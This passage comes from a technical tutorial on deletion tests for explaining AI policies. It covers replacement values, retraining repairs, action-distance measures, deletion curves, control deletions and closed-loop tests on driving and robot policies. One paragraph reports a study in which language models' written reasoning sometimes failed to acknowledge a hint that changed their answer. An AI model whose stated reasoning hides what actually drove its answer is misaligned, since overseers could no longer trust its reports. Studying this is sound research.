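For other architectures, they ranked the edges of each graph twice, once for each kind of removal. They then scored both rankings under both kinds by removing up to half of the edges in order and measuring how much the output changed. This gave 11 usable combinations of dataset and architecture, each with 40 trained networks. How the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal in 10 of the 11. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal it was built for.

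An explanation therefore has an advantage when the tester removes components in the same way as the method that produced it, but not always. In one combination, the ranking built around zeroed messages beat the other under both kinds of removal. With GNNExplainer, which learns which edges matter, each ranking beat the other under its own kind of removal in only four of the 11, although repeated runs on the same graph often disagreed anyway. Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either kind of removal is correct. Taking out the edge seems closer to the claim that a connection between two atoms matters, while zeroing the message seems closer to the claim that the information passing along the connection matters.

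### Inputs unlike anything in training

Any of these replacements can give the policy an input or hidden state that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training. Training never shaped the policy's response to such a state, so a large change in the action may have nothing to do with the deleted component. The test can also underestimate a component's importance. If a tester blacks out the car ahead and the policy brakes because of the black rectangle, the action barely changes even though the car caused the original braking.

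There is good evidence that this happens with image classifiers. Picard and colleagues gave a standard classifier images that contained only the replacement. It assigned a class to most of them with high confidence, although a truly blank image should not favor any class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that random explanations sometimes scored better under plain removal than explanations that matched the known right answer.

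A replacement should remove information without producing a strange input. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They measured removal by how far the classifier's scores fell, and strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space.

One proposal is to make a separate blank image for each network, optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. Pixels from this image then replace the removed ones. This gave a better trade-off than the standard replacement values. But a comparison of two networks then also compares two replacements, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

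#### Retraining the model

The best-known repair is RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a classifier and compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, remove a fixed share of the pixels, say 30%, starting with those that the explanation ranks highest.
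3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as a better explanation.

Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the classifier, but it also produces a different classifier from the one the explanation was about. ROAR therefore measures whether a new model can manage without the removed pixels. Suppose a tester hides the car ahead and retrains a driving policy, which learns to brake in response to the car's shadow. The shadow evidently contains enough information for braking, but the original policy may never have used it. Hooker and colleagues recognised part of this problem. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the explanation was poor or other pixels contained the same information, and ROAR can't distinguish between the two.

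In 2022, Rong and colleagues raised a different objection, that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole can still be recognised as a bird. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each explanation method needs its own retrained models. Retraining a reinforcement learning policy would probably take even more, and a second training run can produce quite different behaviour even with nothing removed.

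#### Imputing the missing values

Rong and colleagues proposed RemOve And Debias (ROAD), which estimates the missing pixels from the rest of the image (imputation) instead of retraining the model. Keeping the original model unchanged is an advantage for testing faithfulness. However, the result depends on the imputation, and an estimate that is too good restores the removed evidence, as with the husky.

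Song and colleagues found a problem that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred heatmap explanations or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so neither can add information about how the model works. Yet the altered heatmaps generally scored better than the originals on three image datasets, most clearly on a collection of bird photographs. The exception was Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse.

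This doesn't quite prove that the blurred explanations were worse, because smoothing a noisy measurement can make its information easier to use even though it adds none. A second comparison is harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues removed 30% of each bird photograph, either as scattered random pixels or as one random block. After retraining, accuracy was 72.7% with scattered pixels removed and 43.8% with a block removed, presumably because neighbouring pixels are similar and the new classifier can work around small gaps. By ROAR's standard, the random block is therefore a much better explanation than the scattered pixels, even though neither was based on the model.

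In a simple linear fit across real explanation methods, the smoothness of the heatmaps also explained 83–96% of the variation in accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that the problem extends to every test that perturbs the input, but they tested only ROAR and ROAD, and only on images.

#### Fine-tuning on random removals

Zheng and colleagues propose a compromise called F-Fidelity. They fine-tune the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the whole, so that gaps become familiar. During the test, they remove a random sample of the elements that the explanation names, and never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole input. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation that names $s$ of them, the share of the explanation they remove is

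$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share the tester would like to remove. If an image has 10,000 pixels, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the explanation covers 4,000 pixels, a tester who wants to remove half of the explanation can remove only a quarter of it, or 1,000 pixels.

The random gaps don't depend on any explanation, so their shapes can't leak information about one into the fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every method. To check the procedure, Zheng and colleagues took good explanation methods and made them progressively worse by adding random errors, so the correct ranking was known. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text.

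The test still runs on an altered model. Fine-tuning with random gaps encourages a model to rely on many parts of the input, so a component that was essential in the original may matter less afterwards. At a minimum, the tester should check that the two models agree on intact inputs. The cap can also make a correct explanation score poorly, if the policy can still recognise a car from the three-quarters of its pixels that remain. Removing 1,000 pixels from one car may still produce an unfamiliar input, because the model was fine-tuned only on scattered gaps.

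| Repair | Model under test | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new model for each explanation method | The new model can learn to use other evidence |
| ROAD | The original | Imputation decides what fills the gap |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned version of the original | The test removes only part of a large explanation |

### How much the replacement changes a ranking

Researchers often use deletion scores to decide which explanation method is best. Picard and colleagues tested how much this choice depends on the replacement value. They applied more than 15 methods to a standard image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, then repeated the deletion test with different replacements. They used 11 replacements across the study, including black, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, two kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of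 the methods changed a great deal from one replacement to another. The rankings were equally unstable for a second classifier, which had a different architecture and was tested with nine replacements.

Even in a weighted sum, the way an input is removed can change which input appears to matter more. For example, suppose the output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with inputs 0.9 and 0.1 and weights 1 and 2. Setting each input to zero in turn changes the output by 0.9 and 0.2, so the first input appears to matter more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each input instead changes the output by 0.5 and 1.0 on average, so the second appears to matter more. Explanation methods that multiply each weight by its input therefore score better when inputs are set to zero, and methods that use only the weight score better when noise is added.

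Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this result, although their proof for noise has a sign error. Positive noise on an input with a positive weight raises the output, but their deletion score is better when the output falls, so ranking the largest weights first would give the worst score rather than the best. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on the input values when inputs are set to zero but not when noise is added.

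The insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds pixels back, gave much more stable rankings. But about 80% of its score came from images far outside the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly return the image to normal. They also tried a published score that subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce the dependence on the replacement, but it still varied across ten replacements.

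A ranking can stay the same when the replacement changes. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, built a classifier that divides a recording into segments and describes each one by its degree of membership in a set of concepts. A segment's memberships always sum to 1. To test which segments mattered, they first replaced the memberships of the highest-ranked segments with zeros. Zeros don't sum to 1, so these values would never occur in normal use. They therefore repeated the test on brain recordings of epileptic seizures with two valid replacements: equal membership in every concept, and the average membership at that position in the training data.

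Their ranking and one from GradientSHAP, a gradient-based method, beat random order under both valid replacements. With equal memberships, the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.751 for their ranking, 0.763 for GradientSHAP and 0.788 for random order. With zeros, their ranking's area was 0.804. If the two runs were otherwise alike, changing the replacement changed their ranking's area by 0.053, more than the 0.037 difference between their ranking and random order with equal memberships.

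Part of that shift may come from the end of the curve. Once every segment is gone, the classifier receives the same input for every recording, and its accuracy equals the share of recordings that belong to whichever class it assigns to that input. That end point depends on the replacement, not on the ranking, so scores from different replacements are not comparable, even where the methods keep the same order.

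### Choosing a replacement and reporting it

The choice of removal method should depend on what the explanation claims. Setting the component to zero suits a claim that it adds something to the action, provided that zero means "off". For a claim about what is special in this state, it is better to use the component's average value or a set of values borrowed from other states, and borrowed values are safer when the component never takes its average value. Renormalising suits a policy whose weights always sum to 1. In-filling suits a claim about an object, but the tester needs to check the filled images to confirm that the evidence is gone. Retraining tests what information is available, and it is a poor choice for testing an explanation of one existing policy.

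If an explanation method works by zeroing components, a deletion test that also zeroes them gives it an advantage. Repeating the test with a second replacement checks for this. In the speed controller, rule 1 has the largest effect under both zeroing and renormalising, so the claim that it matters most holds up, but the claim that rule 2 matters more than rule 3 does not.

A report should state the replacement value, the states it came from, whether the remaining weights could adjust and whether the model was trained further. For the controller, two or three sentences are enough: "We replaced rule 1's contribution with its average over 1,000 states from city driving (−0.9 m/s²), kept the other weights fixed and did not retrain. The action changed from −1.64 to −1.34 m/s². The action was −0.44 m/s² when we used zero as the replacement instead."

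## Measuring the change in the action

For the speed controller, the deletion effect is the difference between two accelerations. Many policies return several numbers at once, or a probability for each action, so the tester has to choose how to measure the distance between two outputs. That choice can change which of two deletions appears to have the larger effect.

### Continuous actions

For an action with several dimensions, the usual distance is Euclidean. Dividing each dimension by its range $R_i$ first makes the dimensions comparable:

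$$d(a, a') = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i - a'_i}{R_i}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose a deletion changes a car's steering angle by 0.1 rad and its acceleration by 1.0 m/s². Without scaling, the distance is $\sqrt{0.01 + 1.00}$ = 1.005, and nearly all of it comes from the acceleration. If the tester records steering in degrees instead, the steering change is 5.7°, the distance is 5.8, and nearly all of it comes from the steering. Dividing each change by its variable's range removes this dependence on units. If steering has a range of 1 rad and acceleration a range of 10 m/s², each has changed by a tenth of its range, and the scaled distance is 0.14.

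The range can be the physical limit or the spread in recorded driving, and the two can differ a lot. On a motorway the steering angle might stay within 0.1 rad, so the same change would cover the whole recorded range. The tester should fix the ranges before looking at any results. Even after scaling, equal changes can have unequal consequences, since a tenth of the steering range may matter far more at high speed than a tenth of the acceleration range.

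### Discrete actions

When the policy gives a probability for each action, the simplest measure is whether the most probable action changes. Two others use the whole distribution. With $p$ for the probabilities before the deletion and $q$ for those after it, total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert p(a) - q(a) \rvert, \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

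Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. These measures can disagree completely:

| Brake / accelerate before | Brake / accelerate after | Choice changes | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.40 | No | 0.39 | 0.46 |

If the policy always takes its most probable action, only the deletion in the top row changes what the car does. But the policy was so close to a tie that almost any disturbance might have changed the action. If the policy instead draws its action at random from the probabilities, the top-row deletion hardly matters, while the bottom-row deletion makes the car accelerate 40% of the time instead of 1%. It makes sense to report both whether the most probable action changed and the total variation.

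KL divergence is harder to interpret. It isn't symmetric, so swapping before and after in the bottom row gives 1.18 instead of 0.46. It can also be very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.99, and one deletion lowers this to 0.01 while another lowers it to 0.0001. Total variation is almost the same for the two deletions (0.98 and 0.99), but KL divergence roughly doubles, from 4.5 to 9.1.

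Some evidence suggests that this causes problems in practice. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They hid either the question or the reasoning from the model while it answered, and measured the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the hidden text. In a model trained to repair code, whose answers had become nearly certain, the score for hiding the question depended strongly on how certain the model was, but in no consistent direction. A gradient-based score varied much more smoothly.

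The KL score for hiding the reasoning also ranked two models in the wrong order. When a hint changed the answer, one model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other's in 54.3%, yet the model that acknowledged hints more often had the lower score. Acknowledging a hint is only a proxy for faithfulness, so this isn't conclusive. The study didn't involve control policies, but training can make those nearly deterministic too. Total variation is a safer default because it never exceeds 1.

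#### Action values

Some networks estimate the value of each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the values are 10 for braking and 8 for accelerating, and a deletion lowers them to 5 and 3. The value of braking has halved, but it still exceeds the value of accelerating by 2. The deletion changed the network's estimate of how good the situation is without affecting the choice of action. To measure the effect on the choice, the tester should subtract a baseline for the state, such as the average value over the actions. The result is called the action's advantage, and for braking it is 1 both before and after the deletion.

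In their 2021 comparison of saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the game screen, Huber and colleagues used insertion tests to measure both the overall value and the advantage of the action the network had originally chosen. When black pixels hid the parts of the screen not yet inserted, the best method in Pac-Man depended on which quantity they measured. Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one patch of the screen at a time, scored 3.08 on value and 1.23 on advantage. SARFA, which combines the fall in the chosen action's probability with a KL-based term for the other actions, scored 0.83 and 1.70. None of the SARFA maps they examined marked the in-game score, which shows how well the game is going but not what to do next, whereas the other methods regularly marked it.

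Huber and colleagues also found a problem with measuring the change across all actions, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. A map that describes what the network learned should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random ones. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed relatively little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the decision. When only the chosen action was measured, randomising that layer changed the maps much more.

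### One deletion or a whole curve

A single deletion tests whether one component is the main cause of the action, while a deletion curve tests a ranking of components. For an image classifier, the area under the curve is easy to interpret because the probability usually starts near 1 and falls towards 0. The area is harder to interpret when the action is an acceleration, which can start and end at any value and can be negative.

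Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted the curve to outputs of this kind. They draw a straight line from the output with nothing deleted to the output with everything deleted, and measure the area between the line and the curve. With $f_j$ for the output after $j$ of $n$ deletions, the deletion area is

$$A = \frac{n+1}{2}\,(f_0 + f_n) - \sum_{j=0}^{n} f_j.$$

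The area is positive when the curve falls below the line, which means that the ranking put the components that raise the output first. Here are all six orders for the original speed controller, with $f$ as the strength of braking in m/s² and zero as the replacement value:

| Order of deletion | Braking after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.64, 0.44, −0.10, 0 | 1.30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.64, 0.44, 0.54, 0 | 0.66 |
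| 2, 1, 3 | 1.64, 1.10, −0.10, 0 | 0.64 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.64, 1.74, 0.54, 0 | −0.64 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.64, 1.10, 1.20, 0 | −0.66 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.64, 1.74, 1.20, 0 | −1.30 |

The area is a poor test of whether the right component is ranked first. The order 1, 3, 2 correctly puts rule 1 first and scores 0.66, while the order 2, 1, 3 puts the wrong rule first and scores 0.64. If the explanation is only that rule 1 is the main cause, deleting rule 1 alone tests it more directly.

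The six areas add up to zero, so a random order has an expected area of zero. Hama and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions, because each component is then as likely to come early as late. Interactions change the result. Let $\Delta_u$ be the part of the change in output that appears only once every component in the set $u$ has gone. For the deletion area, their formula for the average over random orders becomes

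$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{n+1}{2} \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \frac{|u| - 1}{|u| + 1}\, \Delta_u,$$

where $|u|$ is the number of components in the set. Single components drop out because $|u| - 1$ is zero. Suppose a car has two rules, and either one is enough to keep it braking at 1 m/s². The braking goes 1, 1, 0 whichever rule goes first, so the area is −0.5 for both orders. The formula agrees, with $n = 2$ and an interaction of −1. A negative area therefore doesn't mean that a ranking is worse than random. The tester has to run random orders and compare.

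Subtracting the straight line doesn't change which of two rankings scores higher in a given state, because every order has the same end points. It does give the score a useful zero when interactions are weak. It also keeps the action's own units, so the area divided by the number of components is in m/s² per component. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) also treats this area as a useful way to score rankings for regression. One reason is that ranking inputs by Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all orders, gives the largest area in some simple models such as logistic regression. Hama and colleagues show that this isn't true of every model with interactions.

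Their experiments show how much the random order matters. One model predicted the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements of a collision. They tested it on 2,000 collisions, with three choices of replacement values. Among the methods were LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. These are the average deletion areas:

| Replacement values | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Random order |
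|---|---|---|---|
| A similar collision with a very different predicted mass | 16.8 | 15.8 | −0.3 |
| A random collision | 11.8 | 10.9 | −3.8 |
| The average of every measurement | 7.6 | 1.4 | −4.3 |

In the bottom row, LIME's area of 1.4 is better than a random order's by 5.7, which is less than half of Kernel SHAP's advantage. Compared with zero, the same area looks close to worthless. Hama and colleagues point out that the mass can't be negative, which limits how far any deletion can lower the prediction. A limit on how hard a car can brake or accelerate would restrict the area in the same way.

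#### VisionMask

For game-playing agents, a recent example of the original curve is VisionMask, from Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. VisionMask is a separate network that learns to highlight the parts of the screen that support each possible action. To test it, Zuo and colleagues plotted deletion curves for the probability of the agent's original action. The score is the area under the curve as a percentage, so lower is better. They compared VisionMask with five other methods:

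| Environment | VisionMask | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 20.4 | 18.9 | 56.4 |
| Enduro | 32.9 | 33.3 | 37.6 |
| Seaquest | 6.4 | 7.6 | 14.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 17.0 | 18.8 | 39.1 |
| VizDoom | 14.2 | 14.4 | 35.1 |
| Highway driving | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.9 |

VisionMask has the best score in five of the six environments, but some of the margins are small. In highway driving, all six methods are within 1.1 points of each other. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so there is no way to tell whether 19.8 is a good score there or whether any order of pixels would get about 20. The results table also has no measure of spread.

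The replacement value also affects the deletion score. VisionMask needs one during training to fill in the parts of the screen it hides. In Super Mario Bros, its deletion score was 16.8 with black, 18.2 with the average colour, 20.4 with the game's background and 25.0 with blurring. This 8.2-point range is several times the 1.5-point gap between VisionMask and the best other method in the same game.

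### Control deletions

A raw deletion effect means little without a comparison, and control deletions supply one. If $C$ is a set of control components, the effect beyond the controls is

$$D_{k^*}(s) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} D_c(s).$$

There are three common kinds of control:

- A **random** control deletes a component, or the same number of components, chosen by chance. It shows how sensitive the policy is to deletion in general.
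- A **least active** control deletes a component that is off or nearly off. If the action still moves, the procedure itself is probably disturbing the policy.
- A **size-matched** control makes an equally large change somewhere else. It shows whether the component matters for some reason other than the size of the change.

An explanation can easily pass a comparison with the least active control, so this control is more useful for checking the procedure than for supporting the explanation. The size-matched control is the most demanding. In the speed controller, deleting rule 1 removes 0.6 of activity, which rules 2 and 3 can't match because they total only 0.4. The tester can instead compare halving rule 1's activity with deleting rule 2, since each removes 0.3. These change the action by 0.60 and 0.54 m/s², respectively. Deleting rule 1 therefore has the largest effect mainly because the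 rule is more active, not because its recommendation is much stronger. This doesn't refute an explanation that names rule 1, since the rule's high activity is part of why the car brakes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used all three kinds on language models. They were mainly interested in features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after written reasoning. They deleted these shared features from the direct answer and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They also deleted an equal number of the most active features, and two sets of controls from the features that were active only in the direct answer. Two of their results have almost the same raw effect:

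| Deleted features | Llama 3.1 8B on science questions | Gemma 2 9B on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most active | 0.366 | 0.378 |
| Random, same number | 0.195 | 0.035 |
| Random, matched in size | 0.173 | 0.052 |

Random features account for about half of the raw effect in Llama but less than a tenth in Gemma. The top row alone would suggest that the most active features matter equally in both models. Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their random controls as close to zero, which is much more accurate for Gemma than for Llama.

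Even these controls may be too weak for the most active features. Wang and colleagues matched the size of the controls' change to that of deleting the shared features, and deleting the most active ones probably makes a larger change. To check the procedure, they also deleted features that were active only with written reasoning. These should have been inactive in the direct answer, and deleting them had about zero effect.

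Random controls can also show that a whole group of explanations has failed. Huber and colleagues compared several methods with random saliency maps. When they measured advantage and obscured the screen with random pixels, the random maps scored higher than every method in two of the four games, Frostbite (0.40 against 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). These margins are small, so the fair conclusion is that the best methods did no better than chance. Part of the cause was a mismatch between the perturbations used to produce the maps and those used in the test. When SARFA used noise instead of black patches, its score in Frostbite rose to 0.73, but its scores in the tests with black pixels fell to about the random level.

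A control deletion doesn't replace the noise floor, which is how far the action moves through randomness alone when the tester deletes nothing.

### Deleting a pedestrian and relighting the scene

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a deletion test to six publicly released driving policies. Each policy uses camera images to plan a path for the next few seconds, and one also uses laser measurements. They took real images with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited versions of each, one with the pedestrian erased and the gap filled with plausible background, and one with the pedestrian kept but the scene made to look like night. They measured the average distance in metres between the original plan and each new plan over 2.5 seconds.

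They ran a separate object detector to check that the pedestrian was gone. It detected the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian erased and 89.9% of the relit ones. They also pasted patches of filled-in background onto empty road to measure how much the filling alone would move the plan. These patches moved it 5–17% as much as erasing the pedestrian did, so most of the effect of erasing the pedestrian was not an artefact of the editing.

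Erasing the pedestrian moved the plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as relighting did, depending on the policy, and every 95% confidence interval was below 1. When Yang and colleagues kept only the edits that passed the detector check, the ratios were 0.30 to 0.64. Relighting should be irrelevant to the plan, yet it had the larger effect. A tester who looked only at the raw effect of erasing the pedestrian would have missed this and might have concluded that the pedestrian was an important cause of the plan.

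It is less clear that the policies ignore pedestrians. Relighting alters every pixel, so it is a much larger edit than erasing a pedestrian. A careful driver might also slow down at night, although three of the six policies planned to go faster. The patches on empty road are a closer control for the size of the edit, and erasing the pedestrian had a larger effect than they did.

The distance between two plans also doesn't show which way the plan moved. In a second set of 246 scenes, Yang and colleagues found 121 cases across the six policies in which the pedestrian moved the plan appreciably. In 43 of them, the plan kept at least half a metre further from the pedestrian than it would have otherwise, and in 42 it came at least half a metre closer. The car had been standing still in most of these recordings, when leaving the plan alone is usually right, so they also ran the policies as if it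 were moving at 4 or 8 m/s. Across all the speeds, there were 787 cases in which the plan made without seeing the pedestrian came within a metre of them. Seeing the pedestrian produced real avoidance in only 15, or 1.9%. For actions with a meaningful direction, the tester should therefore report the signed change as well as the distance. (Whether the car would have hit anyone is a question about outcomes, which a comparison of plans can't settle.)

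### Which direction counts as good

Deletion tests differ in whether a high or a low score indicates a faithful explanation. A faithful explanation should give a large $D(s)$, a small area under the original deletion curve and a large area in the version by Hama and colleagues.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define the fidelity of an explanation by deleting its top $k$ features and computing

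$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{\lvert f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k}) \rvert}{\lvert f(x) \rvert + \epsilon},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output, $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the input with those features replaced by their averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the output goes from 0.90 to 0.88, the score is 0.98. If it goes from 0.90 to 0.10, the score is 0.11. A score near 1 means that the deletion hardly changed the output, but the paper says that it means a noticeable shift. A few lines later, the paper reads the formula correctly, noting that the score approaches 1 when deletion barely changes the output of a very confident model.

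Ralinirina and colleagues tested models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. For a neural network with explanations from LIME, the score after deleting the top three features was 0.984. They mistakenly take this score as evidence that the features are important, but by their formula it means that deleting them changed the output by only about 1.6% on average. Deleting the top three features from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, changed it by about 16%.

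They then average fidelity with a measure of how stable the explanation is, and call the result a Trust Score. For this network, LIME gets 0.81 and SHAP gets 0.73. If we measure fidelity by the relative change in output instead, LIME gets 0.43 and SHAP gets 0.47, so the order reverses.

Computing the score with nothing deleted reveals this error. The formula then gives 1, the highest possible score, to an explanation that hasn't been tested.

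## From one changed action to changed behaviour

The deletion effect $D(s)$ compares two actions in one state. But a policy acts many times in a run, and each action affects what it observes next. A large change in one action may disappear within a few steps, while a small change repeated at every step may end in failure.

A simple model of a car shows how. Let $e_t$ be the car's distance, at step $t$, from where it would have been without the deletion. Each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $\lambda$, and the deletion adds a new error $\delta_t$:

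$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + \delta_t.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the policy steers back towards its course. If it is above 1, errors grow by themselves. Suppose a deletion pushes the car 1 m off course once, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Twenty steps later the error is $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01 m. Now suppose a deletion pushes the car only 0.05 m at each step, but $\lambda$ is 1.1. After twenty steps the error is

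$$0.05 \times \frac{1.1^{20} - 1}{1.1 - 1} \approx 2.9 \text{ m},$$

and the car has probably left its lane. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the same repeated push would never have moved it more than 0.25 m.

In practice $\lambda$ varies from state to state. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026), a study of robot policies that plan several actions at once, reports that a model could partly predict from the robot's observations whether a small action error would grow or die out, but was worse at predicting how fast it would grow. A deletion can also change $\lambda$. If it removes the component that steers the car back, errors with other causes stop shrinking too.

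### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop deletion, the tester runs the original and the altered policy on the same recorded states and compares their actions. The average effect $\bar{D}$ is an open-loop measure. In a closed-loop deletion, the altered policy acts for itself and meets the states that follow from its own actions. The tester then compares whole runs. If $J$ is the share of runs that succeed, or the average total reward, the closed-loop effect of deleting component $k$ is

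$$\Delta J_k = J(\pi) - J(\pi_{-k}).$$

In an open-loop deletion, both policies act from the same state, so the result supports the claim that the component drives that particular action. A closed-loop deletion supports the claim that the component matters for the task, but it is weaker evidence about any single action. The two runs soon reach different states, so a later difference in their actions may come from the state rather than the missing component.

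An action can change a lot without affecting the outcome of the task. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, give an example from Pong. Just after hitting the ball towards its opponent, the agent can move at random for a few steps with little risk, because it has time to get back into position. An open-loop test in those states could find that a deletion reverses the paddle's direction, even though the result of the game would be the same.

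The opposite mismatch appears in a robot policy that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One version of the policy had no reading of the arm's own position. On recorded demonstrations it was as accurate as the full policy, with an error 0.93 to 1.03 times as large. When it controlled the arm, its success rate on one group of tasks was 18.2%, compared with 99.6% for the full policy. (Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal actions, so $D(s)$ between the two versions could have been larger than these errors suggest.)

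Chen and colleagues then restarted runs from just before the grasp and let each version continue:

| Version that continues | From successful runs of the full policy | From failed runs without the arm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Without the arm reading | 38.9% | 5.6% |

Nearly all of the failing runs could still succeed if the full policy took over. The version without the reading did much better from the full policy's states than from its own, which suggests that its earlier actions had led it to states it couldn't handle. Part of that gap is due to selection, because the states in the last column all come from runs that this version had already failed.

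A small open-loop change can even be a bad sign. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measures how strongly policies react to errors in their readings on recorded states (open loop) and how often they succeed when they act (closed loop). Across 16 policies of one type on one task, those that reacted least tended to succeed least, even with perfect readings (rank correlation 0.93), and the least reactive policy was the most fragile in closed loop.

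### Deleting features in robot policies

Jin and colleagues ran the closed-loop test on two vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven numbers, each chosen from 256 fixed values. π0.5 produces continuous movements and has two parts: a backbone that processes the images and instruction, and an action expert that generates the movements. Both policies attempted LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

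The components were features from sparse autoencoders. The encoder turns the list $h$ of numbers in one layer into feature activities $z$, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of $h$ from them:

$$\text{Dec}(z) = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction in which feature $i$ pushes the layer, and $b$ is a constant. For OpenVLA, the encoder turned 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, of which about 64 were on at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the moment the gripper closes.

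#### What the autoencoder leaves out

Before deleting anything, Jin and colleagues replaced $h$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction, $\text{Dec}(z)$, and ran the policy. The reconstruction was nearly identical to the original layer, but OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8% at the best of the four layers they tried, and to 0.2% or less at the other three. At one of those layers, the autoencoder had captured 99.9% of the variance. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at every layer.

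Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to its use of fixed action values, because a small error can move a number to a different value. In a typical failed run, the robot almost stopped. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept giving the same near-zero action. An open-loop test would miss this, since the recorded states move on whatever the policy does.

π0.5 isn't immune to small reconstruction errors either. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used autoencoders that averaged over the 50 positions in which π0.5 represents its coming actions. These captured more than 95% of the variance, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

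To delete features without this damage, Jin and colleagues changed the chosen activities from $z$ to $z'$ and added only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original layer:

$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z).$$

Setting the activity of feature $k$ to zero gives $h' = h - z_k d_k$. For example, suppose $h = (2.0, 1.0)$ and two features have activities 1.5 and 0.8 and directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. With $b = 0$, the decoder returns $(1.9, 0.8)$, leaving a reconstruction error of $(0.1, 0.2)$. Deleting the first feature with this edit gives $(0.5, 1.0)$. Using the edited reconstruction alone would give $(0.4, 0.8)$, which also removes the part of $h$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

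With nothing deleted, $h'$ equals $h$, so the OpenVLA deletions start from the intact policy at 68.0%. If Jin and colleagues had used the reconstruction alone, they would have started from a damaged policy at 34.8%. Whatever the autoencoder leaves out matters to OpenVLA, as the drop to 34.8% shows, but deleting features can't test it.

#### Four ways to choose the features

To choose features by what the robot was doing, Jin and colleagues first looked for events in its movements. They approximated the path of the gripper with straight segments and took the points where the segments met, which often fell at moments such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar points from different runs of the same task into events. They then compared four rankings:

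- **Event-aligned:** the feature's activity spikes, rises or falls within five steps of an event. Constant activity scores zero, however high it is.
- **Active near events:** the feature has a high average activity in the same windows.
- **Active throughout:** the feature has a high average activity over all steps.
- **Random:** a random choice among features that are on at least once and that none of the other rankings selected.

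They took the top five features from each ranking for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5, and deleted one feature at a time for the whole run. These are the average success rates in percent, with one of the four backbone layers shown:

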